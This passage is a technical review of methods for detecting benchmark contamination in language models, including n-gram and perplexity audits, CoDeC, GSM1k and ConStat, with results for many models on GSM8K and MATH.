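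Looking at the drop on the test split separately is more informative. Measured by perplexity, it was 47.6% for Aquila2-34B, more than twice the 21.9% that spilled over to held-back GSM8K questions in the trial. That fits the known leak. But Qwen-14B and Aquila-7B, an earlier BAAI model, also had test drops above 35%. These could reflect leaked test questions or heavier training on the training split, and an auditor can't tell which from these results.

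On MATH, the two larger Qwen models look more suspicious than the small differences between their training and test drops suggest. Qwen-14B completed 61.4% of the 5-grams in the original test questions but only 42.3% of those in the paraphrases, a relative drop of 31%. Its drop on the training split was 34%, so the difference was only 3.2 points. Llama 3 8B had almost the same difference, 3.1 points, but its two drops were only 8.9% and 5.8%, so the difference alone would not distinguish the two models.

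Qwen-14B most likely trained on many of the MATH test questions. Spillover from the training split is unlikely to explain its result. In the trial on MATH, the drop in 5-gram accuracy on held-back questions never exceeded 11%. InternLM2-20B and Aquila2-34B had training drops about as large as Qwen-14B's, but much smaller drops on the test split. Later research also found signs of contamination in Qwen-14B's successor, Qwen2.5. Training on the test questions need not have been a mistake, since any developer who used OpenAI's enlarged MATH training set would have trained on most of the original test split.

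### Single questions that a model knows by heart

N-gram accuracy can also flag individual questions. If a model correctly predicts the 5-grams at all five starting points in a question, Xu and colleagues treat that question as a suspected leak. Qwen-1.8B did this for 223 of 3,000 GSM8K training questions, 67 of 3,000 MATH training questions and 25 of 3,000 MATH test questions.

Qwen-1.8B completed all five 5-grams for 25 test questions, less than 1% of the sample. Yi-34B, a much larger model, completed nearly as many MATH test 5-grams overall (36.8%, against 39.9% for Qwen-1.8B) but did not complete all five for any question. Qwen-1.8B had therefore probably seen at least some of the 25, rather than completing them all through fluency and luck. The count doesn't show how it came across them or whether they affected its score.

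Counting only the questions for which a model completes all five 5-grams can miss a wider leak. Qwen-14B completed all five for only eight MATH test questions, but it completed at least four for 44% of the test questions, compared with 12% for Aquila2-34B and under 6% for Yi-34B. Completing four of five is weaker evidence that any single question leaked, but the difference between the models supports the suspicion that much of the test split was in Qwen-14B's training data.

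None of the 14 models in this part of the audit completed all five 5-grams for any GSM8K test question, not even Aquila2-34B, which had trained on the whole test set. Where the original solution has "####" before the final number, Aquila2-34B wrote "The answer is", so it had probably trained on a reformatted copy. Zhang and colleagues report that BAAI converted some of its data into question-and-answer templates late in pretraining, which may have changed the wording. Aquila2-34B didn't complete four of the five 5-grams for any test question either, so the copy may well have differed in other places too.

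ChatGLM2-6B similarly often replaced "####" with "Answer:" followed by the command that draws a box around a number. Such changes affect perplexity less, because one unexpected marker raises the average surprise, but the well-predicted tokens around it still lower it.

Xu and colleagues also tried looser matching, which accepts continuations that differ slightly from the original. Under the loosest rule, the number of MATH test questions flagged for Qwen-1.8B rose from 25 to 51. For Aquila2-34B, the number rose from 7 to 35 on the MATH test but stayed at zero on GSM8K. Looser matching also flagged a few MATH questions for models with little other sign of a leak, such as Phi-1.5, so very small counts are weak evidence of a leak.

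### When a percentage misleads

Dividing by the original accuracy lets auditors compare strong and weak models, but it can exaggerate tiny changes. Phi-2, another small Microsoft model, completed 8.61% of the 10-grams in GSM8K's training split and 6.77% of those in the paraphrases, a fall of 1.84 points but a relative drop of 21.4%. Its accuracy on the test split barely dropped, so the difference between the two relative drops was 20.7 points. Qwen-1.8B had a similar difference of 22.8 points, but its accuracy on the training split fell by 31.8 points, from 44.1% to 12.3%.

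The perplexity results do not support the suspicion about Phi-2, whose difference on GSM8K was −2.0, the lowest of all 31 models. Xu and colleagues warn that the relative figures are unreliable when the absolute drop is small. Phi-2's results suggest checking both that drop and a second measure before suspecting any model.

### The Benchmark Transparency Card

Xu and colleagues proposed a Benchmark Transparency Card, a form that developers would publish with each new model to disclose what auditors now have to infer. For every benchmark, developers would state whether they had trained the model on the training, validation or test set, how many examples they had used and whether anyone had paraphrased or reformatted them. They would also state whether they had used the benchmark to tune settings, which can inflate a score without any leak, and describe how they ran the tests and calculated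 the scores.

There is little sign that developers have adopted it. *BenchmarkCards*, a 2025 proposal with a similar name, documents a benchmark's aims, methods, data sources and limitations, not how a particular model used the benchmark.

A completed card would answer many of the audit's questions about training splits, because developers usually know when they have deliberately included one in the training data. It would be less useful for identifying accidental leaks. BAAI says it had always followed the rule of keeping test data out of training data, and it learned about the GSM8K questions only afterwards. If it had filled in a card when it released Aquila2, it would probably have written, in good faith, that the model had not been trained on the test questions.

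## Can adding context to a question expose memorised text?

The audit of 31 models compared each benchmark question with paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, so the results depended partly on how those paraphrases were worded. A newer method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), needs no reference set. It compares how well a model predicts a question on its own with how well it predicts the same question after another question from the same benchmark.

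*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that language models usually predict a text better after a similar one, which shows the style, vocabulary and format. A model trained heavily on a benchmark has already learned these, so putting another benchmark question before the text helps little. It may even disrupt the model's memory of the exact wording and make the text harder to predict.

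### How CoDeC calculates its score

The auditor first runs the model on a benchmark item x by itself and averages the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) that it gives to the item's tokens. Next the auditor puts another item c, chosen at random from the same benchmark, in front of x and calculates the average again, still counting only the tokens of x. If ℓ(x) is the average without context and ℓ(x | c) the average with it, the change is

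Δ(x) = ℓ(x | c) − ℓ(x).

A negative Δ means that the context raised the perplexity of x. The contamination score for a benchmark of N items is the share with a negative change:

score = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N × 100%.

Suppose an auditor tests a model on four GSM8K questions and gets these invented results.

| Question | Alone | With context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks | −1.20 | −0.95 | +0.25 |
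| Henry's toys | −0.40 | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Hana's stamps | −1.05 | −0.90 | +0.15 |
| Emil's family | −1.10 | −1.02 | +0.08 |

Only Henry's question became harder to predict, so the score is 25%. The size of each change doesn't matter.

Zawalski and colleagues average Δ over five random choices of context. They ignore the first ten tokens of x because the switch from the context to x affects the predictions there. About 100 items are enough for a fairly stable score.

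Pythia 1.4B, which did not train on GSM8K, illustrates the effect. One GSM8K question asks how many students are in a class after some transfers. Most of its tokens became more likely when a question about ticket prices at a ball game preceded it, even though the topics are unrelated. Pythia did train on physics abstracts. Nearly all the tokens in an abstract about trapping ultracold atoms became less likely when it followed one about a trapped ion, despite the shared vocabulary.

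### How well does it separate seen from unseen data?

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. They scored each model on datasets from its training text and on datasets published too late to be in it, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups.

Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two seen datasets score 90% and 50%, and two unseen ones score 60% and 10%. The seen dataset scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

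CoDeC's AUC was 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the model's loss alone. But the seen datasets were mostly text such as web pages, scientific papers and code, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so some of the separation could have come from the kind of text rather than from whether the model had been trained on it.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ran a test that largely removes this problem. They took 16 collections of text, including GSM8K and MATH-500, and fine-tuned 14 open models on random selections of these collections, four selections per model. Even with this random assignment, CoDeC reached an AUC of 0.951, so it clearly responds to training, at least when the training is this concentrated.

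Zawalski and colleagues treated scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of it. On the method's project page, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) have since lowered the limit for "no evidence" to 40%. They recommend comparing models on the same benchmark, ideally including a model trained before the benchmark was published.

It also helps to compare a model's contamination scores on several benchmarks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored over 99% on every dataset that Zawalski and colleagues tried. Its scores were high because training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text, not because it had memorised every dataset. It tended to end the passage and start a dialogue instead.

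### Scores for five models on MATH and GSM8K

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, October 2026) uses CoDeC to check the material used to test a new training method. Pythia-1.4B is the clean reference because its training text dates from before the release of MATH and GSM8K. The paper's table also includes iGSM, a set of program-generated word problems, and GSM8K+, an altered version of GSM8K.

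| Model | MATH | GSM8K | iGSM | GSM8K+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No model passes the 80% mark, but all four newer models score well above Pythia on both benchmarks. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that parts of MATH and GSM8K were in the pretraining data of all four, and that Falcon3 was the most contaminated.

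The near-zero scores on the other two sets are weaker evidence than they seem. Program-generated problems tend to follow fixed patterns, so seeing one iGSM problem probably helps a model predict the next, regardless of its training data. Zawalski and colleagues found that extremely repetitive datasets score close to zero even when the model has trained on them.

GSM8K+ keeps GSM8K's questions but redefines the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division differently in each one. Senatorov and colleagues argue that since the wording is otherwise the same, only memorisation of the original text can explain why GSM8K scores higher. But every GSM8K+ item also includes its new definitions, and one item's definitions make the next item's much easier to predict. This alone could push GSM8K+'s score to zero. Zawalski and colleagues found that even adding labels lowers the score on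 data the model has trained on.

After Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K+, only 0.2% of its final answers were right under the new definitions, while 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers. They offer this as another sign of memorisation, but it doesn't show that Qwen3-4B remembered the original answers, because a model that ignored the new definitions and did ordinary arithmetic would also get them.

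### Leaked test questions or a familiar style?

High scores on GSM8K do not show that its test questions leaked, because most of the questions Senatorov and colleagues used come from the official training split. They divided 7,043 GSM8K questions into their own training and test sets. The official test split has only 1,319 questions, so more than 80% of theirs must be official training questions. By the same reasoning, about half or more of their MATH questions come from that benchmark's training split.

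Even a high CoDeC score on the official test split would be ambiguous. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Rewording the training text did not prevent this. CoDeC can therefore detect paraphrased leaks that an n-gram search would miss, but it can't reliably distinguish them from training on similar questions.

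Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested this weakness. They used CoDeC to score four sizes of Pythia on four parts of its training corpus, using both the training text and a held-out test split. CoDeC marked all 32 combinations as contaminated, so it was right about the 16 training sets and wrong about the 16 test sets. Across CoDeC and two other methods, 201 of 335 verdicts were right. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare models, not to certify that a particular benchmark is clean or contaminated.

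Results for Qwen2.5 are more encouraging. Zawalski and colleagues report CoDeC scores of 100% on GSM8K's training split and 27% on its test split. They say Qwen's developers deliberately trained on the training split but left out questions that overlapped heavily with the test. If familiarity with the style always raised the score, the test split should have scored much higher. A large gap between the splits is therefore informative. NVIDIA, where CoDeC originated, has a ready-made version of the audit called *codec* that scores the splits separately. Similar scores are harder to interpret, because the cause could be leaked test questions or a shared style.

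On the project page, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 86% on AIME 2024, while Llama 4 Scout scores 21%. Phi's score is also well above its own 38% to 58% on five other benchmarks. This gap makes it plausible that Phi was trained on AIME 2024 or close copies of it, although heavy training on decades of older AIME papers could have a similar effect by making the style familiar.

Zawalski and colleagues note that CoDeC measures familiarity, and that a high score does not necessarily mean inflated accuracy. A model may have been trained on a question without its answer. For MATH-500, several models had high CoDeC scores on the questions, but all had fairly low scores on the solutions.

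Low scores are ambiguous too, especially for large models. The 253-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron scored below 20% on every benchmark, while a related 4-billion-parameter model scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that large models rely less on memorisation. But the two models also had different training data, and a large model might have been trained on a benchmark without showing the drop that CoDeC measures.

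### An audit that needs only output tokens

CoDeC requires token probabilities, so auditors can't use it on most closed models. Lau and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, presents a version that needs only the tokens a model writes. The auditor gives the model the true text up to some position, with and without added context, and checks whether the model's next token matches the original. Unlike n-gram accuracy, this method checks single tokens and tests the effect of added context.

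At most positions, the context makes no difference. At about one in ten, it turns a wrong prediction into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. The score counts only these changes, or flips:

score = right-to-wrong flips / all flips × 100%.

In one patent text that Pythia-410M had trained on, context corrected two predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 85%. In a patent text from 2025, it corrected ten and spoiled one, for a score of 9%.

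Testing every position would take a lot of computation, so the method tests at most 16 per text. It takes the three most similar texts in the dataset, judged by the words they share, and uses the first 100 tokens of each as context. It then looks for runs of at least two tokens that occur in both the context and the text under test. The last token of each shared run is a candidate for prediction. For example, the question about the class asks "How many students" and the one about tickets asks "How many dollars". When the class question is tested with the ticket question in its context, "many" becomes a candidate, because the context directly shows that "many" can follow "How". The method ignores the first ten tokens, ranks the candidates by the length of the shared run and tests the top 16, taking earlier positions first when there is a tie.

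With two queries per position, testing 100 texts takes at most 3,200 queries. On 11 open models with known training data, the scores separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.952, almost the same as CoDeC's 0.961 in the same test. At a threshold that allowed about 5% false alarms, the method flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and nine of 179 unseen ones. For single texts, the AUC was only 0.780, so the method is much less useful for deciding whether a particular question leaked.

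The seen and unseen datasets again contained different kinds of text. A simple classifier that used only the texts, not a language model, distinguished them with an AUC of 0.718. In the experiment with random selections of training text, the new method's AUC fell to 0.858.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the score depends on training. Lau and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on GSM8K, on the coding benchmark MBPP, on both or on neither. After training on GSM8K alone, the score was 53% on GSM8K and 7% on MBPP. After training on MBPP alone, it was 7% on GSM8K and 64% on MBPP. Training on both gave scores of around 60% on each benchmark, and training on neither gave 6% to 7%.

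### The trial on five commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tried the method on five commercial models, for no more than $133 in total. They used AIME 2026 and Reddit posts from 2026 as controls, since these were probably too new to be in the training data. The table gives some of the scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2026 (control) | Reddit 2026 (control) |
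|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 16% (11–20) | 42% (34–51) | 30% (18–41) | 46% (39–53) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% (22–32) | 40% (29–50) | 52% (36–67) | 48% (40–56) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% (43–56) | 52% (46–59) | 50% (37–61) | 48% (39–58) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% (0–3) | 33% (0–100) | no flips | 20% (0–55) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% (7–28) | 100% (0–100) | no flips | 0% (0–0) |

The results for the two Claude models are unusable. To make a chat model continue a text, Lau and colleagues put the text at the start of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Without context, Claude still answered as an assistant about 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, and it produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Opus's score of 100% on MATH-500 comes from three flips in a single question.

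Kimi and the DeepSeek models did continue the text, but their scores on the benchmarks were not clearly higher than on the controls. This doesn't show that they are uncontaminated, because the method also failed to identify text that they had very probably trained on. Their scores on Wikipedia articles from an older training corpus were 49% for Kimi, 42% for DeepSeek-V3 and 58% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all close to their scores on the Reddit posts.

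Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal mainly to how well these models predict text in general. Adding context can only correct predictions that were wrong or spoil ones that were right. Suppose an auditor tests 1,600 positions. A model that predicts 60% of the tokens without context leaves 640 errors that context might correct. A model that predicts 98% leaves only 32, and its correct predictions are probably so confident that context rarely changes them. The score then depends on only a few changed predictions, both for a model that has memorised the text and for one that is simply good at predicting it.

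High accuracy may also raise the score on new text. When context has few errors left to correct, the correct predictions it makes wrong are a larger share of the flips. This may partly explain why the controls scored 30% to 52% on Kimi and the DeepSeek models, while unseen text usually scored below 10% on the small fine-tuned models. Another possible reason is that some of the control text was in the training data, since the training cutoffs of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not public.

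The controls were also far from ideal. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates audits that fail because the clean text doesn't match the benchmark from those that are too small to detect a leak. The trial was vulnerable on both counts, because Reddit posts are very different from competition problems and only 25 of the AIME 2026 questions were long enough to use.

Some providers no longer allow prefilling on their newer models, so this audit cannot be run on those models in its current form. Auditors can still study the models' answers, for example by having GPT models answer without reasoning.

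## Do models do worse on newly written questions of the same kind?

Token predictions can suggest that a model has seen a benchmark, but they don't measure how much this raised its score. A more direct approach is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. The gap estimates score inflation if the two sets are equally hard, but matching them is difficult. The comparison needs only the model's final answers, so it also works on closed models.

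### How Scale AI built GSM1k

The best-known set of this kind is GSM1k, which has 1,205 questions modelled on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training and test data, commissioned it for their 2024 audit of grade-school arithmetic.

The writers were all based in the United States and earned $20 to $25 an hour. Writing and checking the questions cost about $180,000. According to Scale AI's *Math*, the page of a former leaderboard that used GSM1k, the company screened 44 writers. The team included grade-school mathematics teachers and people with backgrounds in physics, computer science and economics.

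For each task, a writer saw three GSM8K questions and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Writers could not use chatbots, paraphrase the examples or reuse a setting, such as a trip to the grocery store. Questions could involve only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the answer had to be a positive whole number. In one GSM1k question, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 on the trade. The solver has to find the price at which he should sell each share, which is $44.

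Other people then solved each question without seeing the intended answer. If they got a different answer, Zhang and colleagues discarded the question. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this step, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit.

To keep GSM1k from leaking, they published only 50 of its questions. They promised to release the rest by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models scored 95%. They also held back extra questions in case the main set leaked through the providers of closed models, who had to be sent the questions for testing.

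### Matching the difficulty of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues matched the new questions to GSM8K by number of steps and size of answer. GSM8K's worked solutions mark each calculation with a tag, so a program could count the steps, and the writers produced the same proportion of questions at each step count. The count is a rough guide to difficulty, because the tags are inconsistent and a question with few steps can still be tricky. Language models also make more mistakes with large numbers, and the new answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's. The researchers dropped 170 questions, which brought the two sets closer together and left the final 1,205.

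They then used human annotators to check that GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen annotators saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 annotators solved as many questions as they could in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 GSM1k questions, so the new questions were no harder for people and perhaps a little easier. But a test with 14 people is too small to detect a small difference, and it mostly measures speed.

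The last check used language models too old to have trained on GSM8K. GPT-2 XL scored 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k. The similar scores are reassuring, but they are very weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because the model failed almost every question in both.

Pythia-12B, another model in the full results, was also trained on text that predates GSM8K. It scored 3.6% on GSM8K and 2.5% on GSM1k with one prompt, and 4.9% and 3.0% with another. This is weak evidence that GSM1k may be slightly harder for a model that has seen neither set, because a few such differences will arise by chance among dozens of models.

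### Which models did worse?

The published results cover 63 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and many open-weight models. Before each question, the prompt gave five worked examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training split. A program took the last number in each response as the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that had eight worked examples from outside GSM8K and a slightly different answer format. In the table, which gives some of the results, a negative drop means that the model did better on GSM1k.

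| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
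| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 36.4% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Of the 63 models, 52 did worse on GSM1k with the standard prompt, but the median drop was only 1.7 points. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so a drop of less than 4 points could easily be due to chance. Seventeen models had a significant drop by a two-sided test at the 5% level.

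Even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems. Yi-6B-Chat kept more than four-fifths of its score. Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues name Phi and Mistral as the families that overfit most consistently, and report a weaker pattern in Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama. The published figures support this better for Phi than for Mistral. Phi's six models dropped by 3.8 points on average, while Mistral's own ten dropped by 2.3, close to the average of 2.1 for all 63 models. With the alternative prompt, Mistral's models dropped by 0.9 points, less than the overall average of 1.5. Math-Shepherd, which had the second-largest drop, is a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers trained further on mathematics.

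The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Some of their scores were too low because the program misread their answers, so people read the responses of 11 models and picked out the answers by hand. Claude 3 Opus's score then rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K and from about 82% to 95.2% on GSM1k. With hand marking, the ten strongest models scored between 1.7 points lower and 0.6 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

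The format of the answer can distort the gap much more for other models. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and did 3.1 points better on GSM1k. With the alternative prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and did 6.4 points worse on GSM1k. Auditors using different prompts would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about this model.

### Why the maximum drop fell from 13 points to 8

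The first version of the audit, from May 2024, reported a maximum drop of 13 points. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year reported a maximum of 8 points, but Zhang and colleagues still give the earlier figure in a summary on Scale AI's website.

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues used 1,250 questions and the testing software's default settings, which cut off each response after 256 tokens. They later noticed that this cut off some models before they had finished their chain of thought. For the published version, they raised the limit to 1,000 tokens and used the final set of 1,205 questions. They don't say how much each change contributed to the difference in results, but the token limit is the more likely cause. If a model writes slightly longer solutions to the new questions, a tight limit cuts off more of them, and the lost answers look like overfitting.

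### Do the models with larger gaps also predict GSM8K better?

A drop in accuracy on new questions may have causes other than memorisation. If memorisation is the cause, the models with the largest drops should also assign the highest probabilities to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the models whose token probabilities they could read. They calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test set, rather than per token as for perplexity, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

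They then ranked the models by this measure and by the size of their drop, and compared the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but it is more likely the correlation itself, because a correlation of 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) across a few dozen models would have a much smaller p-value. If so, the probability ranking accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of drops.

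Some models clearly don't fit the pattern. Mixtral 8x22B gave GSM8K the lowest probability of all and its Instruct version gave it the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts (2.0 and 2.6 points). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this passed on correct solutions to GSM8K questions but not the questions. The Llemma models gave GSM8K a high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Their training data is public, and their developers found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it.

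Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorisation explains part of the overfitting. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

The correlation is weak evidence that test questions leaked, because a model can also assign higher probabilities to GSM8K questions if it trained on the official training split or is good at predicting word problems in general. Comparing the model's probabilities for GSM8K and GSM1k would have reduced this problem, but the measure uses only GSM8K.

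### Could the new questions simply be harder?

The matching makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but a small one is harder to rule out and could explain much of the pattern in the results.

If the new questions are slightly harder, mid-range models can appear to overfit while the strongest do not, even if none of them had seen any test questions. For example, if each model's ratio of wrong to right answers rises by 20%, a model that scored 50% on the old questions would score 45.5% on the new ones, while a model that scored 95% would score 94.1%. In the GSM1k results with the standard prompt, all 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k.

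*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, makes a similar objection. It argues that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is equally consistent with memorisation, imperfect matching, extra difficulty that the matching missed, or a model's overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. The paper proposes testing how well superficial features alone can separate GSM8K from GSM1k. A result near 0.5, no better than chance, would be independent evidence that the matching worked.

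Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B scored nearly the same on GSM8K, but on GSM1k Phi-2's score was 6.3 points lower and Llama 2 70B's was 0.8 points lower. If GSM1k is harder, it should be harder for both models, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Phi-2 lost so much more.

### ConStat's prediction from other models

ConStat, the test by Dekoninck and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison systematically, so the two sets of questions don't need to be equally hard.

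The auditor tests a group of reference models on the benchmark and on a reference set. The scores on each are sorted from lowest to highest and paired by rank, lowest with lowest and so on up to the highest. A smooth curve H through these pairs converts a score on the reference set into an expected score on the benchmark. If the audited model scores s on the benchmark and r on the reference set, its estimated inflation is

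δ = s − H(r).

Suppose five reference models get these invented scores.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| GSM8K | 24% | 40% | 54% | 70% | 84% |

The new questions are evidently a little harder than GSM8K's. An audited model scores 50% on them and 63% on GSM8K, a gap of 13 points. But the curve predicts that a model scoring 50% on the new questions will score 54% on GSM8K, so the difference in difficulty accounts for 4 of the 13 points, and the estimated inflation is the remaining 9.

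Without the correction, a comparison can also understate inflation. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference set and 72% on the benchmark, a difference of 12 points. But the benchmark is much harder, and the curve predicts a score of only 37% on it, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

ConStat uses a bootstrap to test whether such an estimate could be due to chance. It randomly resamples the reference models and the questions in each set, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and recalculates δ. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which models and questions the auditor happened to use.

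In the example, the recalculated values would scatter around 9 roughly as the estimate scatters around the true inflation. If the true inflation were zero, the estimate would be 9 points too high. Recalculated values above 18 are more than 9 points too high, so the p-value is their share of all the recalculated values. The bootstrap also gives a lower bound on the true inflation. If 95% of the values are below 14, which is 5 points above the estimate, the bound is 5 points below the estimate, or 4 points.

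### How well does ConStat work?

Dekoninck and colleagues compared each benchmark with up to three kinds of reference set, each testing for a different form of inflation. Paraphrased questions show whether a model depends on the exact wording. New questions in the same style show whether its score carries over to other questions of the kind, and a separate benchmark on the same task shows whether it carries over to a different style. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the paraphrases and about 1,000 new questions per benchmark. The separate benchmark for GSM8K was MathQA.

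ConStat was tested on copies of Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 deliberately trained on half of a benchmark. The other half was used to measure how much this training inflated the score. With new questions as the reference set, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models across four benchmarks.

On GSM8K, it detected 17 of 18. It missed a copy of Phi-2, estimating that the score was inflated by 2.3 points when the measured inflation was 6.5. Its estimates for the other 17 were all somewhat too high, and the average estimate across all 18 was 3.6 points above the average measured inflation. Small estimates therefore deserve some caution.

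The trial also showed why the choice of reference set matters. One copy of Llama 2 was trained only on paraphrases of the GSM8K test questions, which inflated its score by about 50 points. Comparing that score with its score on paraphrased questions revealed no inflation, because the model did well on any wording of the test questions. The estimate was 56 points when new questions were used for the comparison instead.

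### Results for Mistral, Llama, Yi and the leaderboard's top three

For the main audit, Dekoninck and colleagues chose 20 reference models from well-known developers and added a hypothetical model that guesses at random. The reference models may have inflated scores too, so they tested each one against the rest. None depended on the exact wording of a benchmark, but some scored significantly higher on a benchmark than their results on the new questions predicted. The table gives the main results for that comparison. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense.

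| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated inflation in points | 95% lower bound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 70B | ARC | 69.0% | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 81.6% | 2.1 | −1.5 | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | GSM8K | 55.8% | −0.4 | −4.4 | 59% |
| Yi-34B | HellaSwag | 86.2% | 6.5 | 4.4 | below 0.01% |
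| Yi-34B | ARC | 64.0% | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| Experiment26-7B | GSM8K | 74.5% | 7.6 | 3.2 | 0.2% |
| Mistroll-7B-v2.2 | GSM8K | 74.5% | 7.3 | 3.1 | 0.3% |
| Multi_verse_model | GSM8K | 74.7% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 0.5% |

In mathematics, the evidence of contamination in Llama and Yi is weak. The statistically significant results for both Llama models come from other benchmarks. On GSM8K, Yi-34B's score was inflated by an estimated 4 points or so, with a p-value of 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

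Mistral-7B had the clearest result on GSM8K among the reference models, and Dekoninck and colleagues removed it from the group before testing other families. They kept the two Llama models. Keeping them makes false accusations less likely but may lead ConStat to underestimate how inflated other models' scores are.

The last three models in the table were the top three 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, on May 4, 2024. Leaked questions are one possible cause of their inflated scores. Another is selection. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and many developers merged existing models in different ways and kept the merges with the best benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of this leaderboard and found that many did substantially worse on GSM1k.

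The four InternLM2 models did not score significantly higher on the official GSM8K test than on new questions. In the token-prediction audit by Xu and colleagues, InternLM2-7B had shown some of the strongest signs of training on GSM8K's training split. The two findings are compatible, because practice on the training split may help about as much with new GSM8K-style questions as with the official test.

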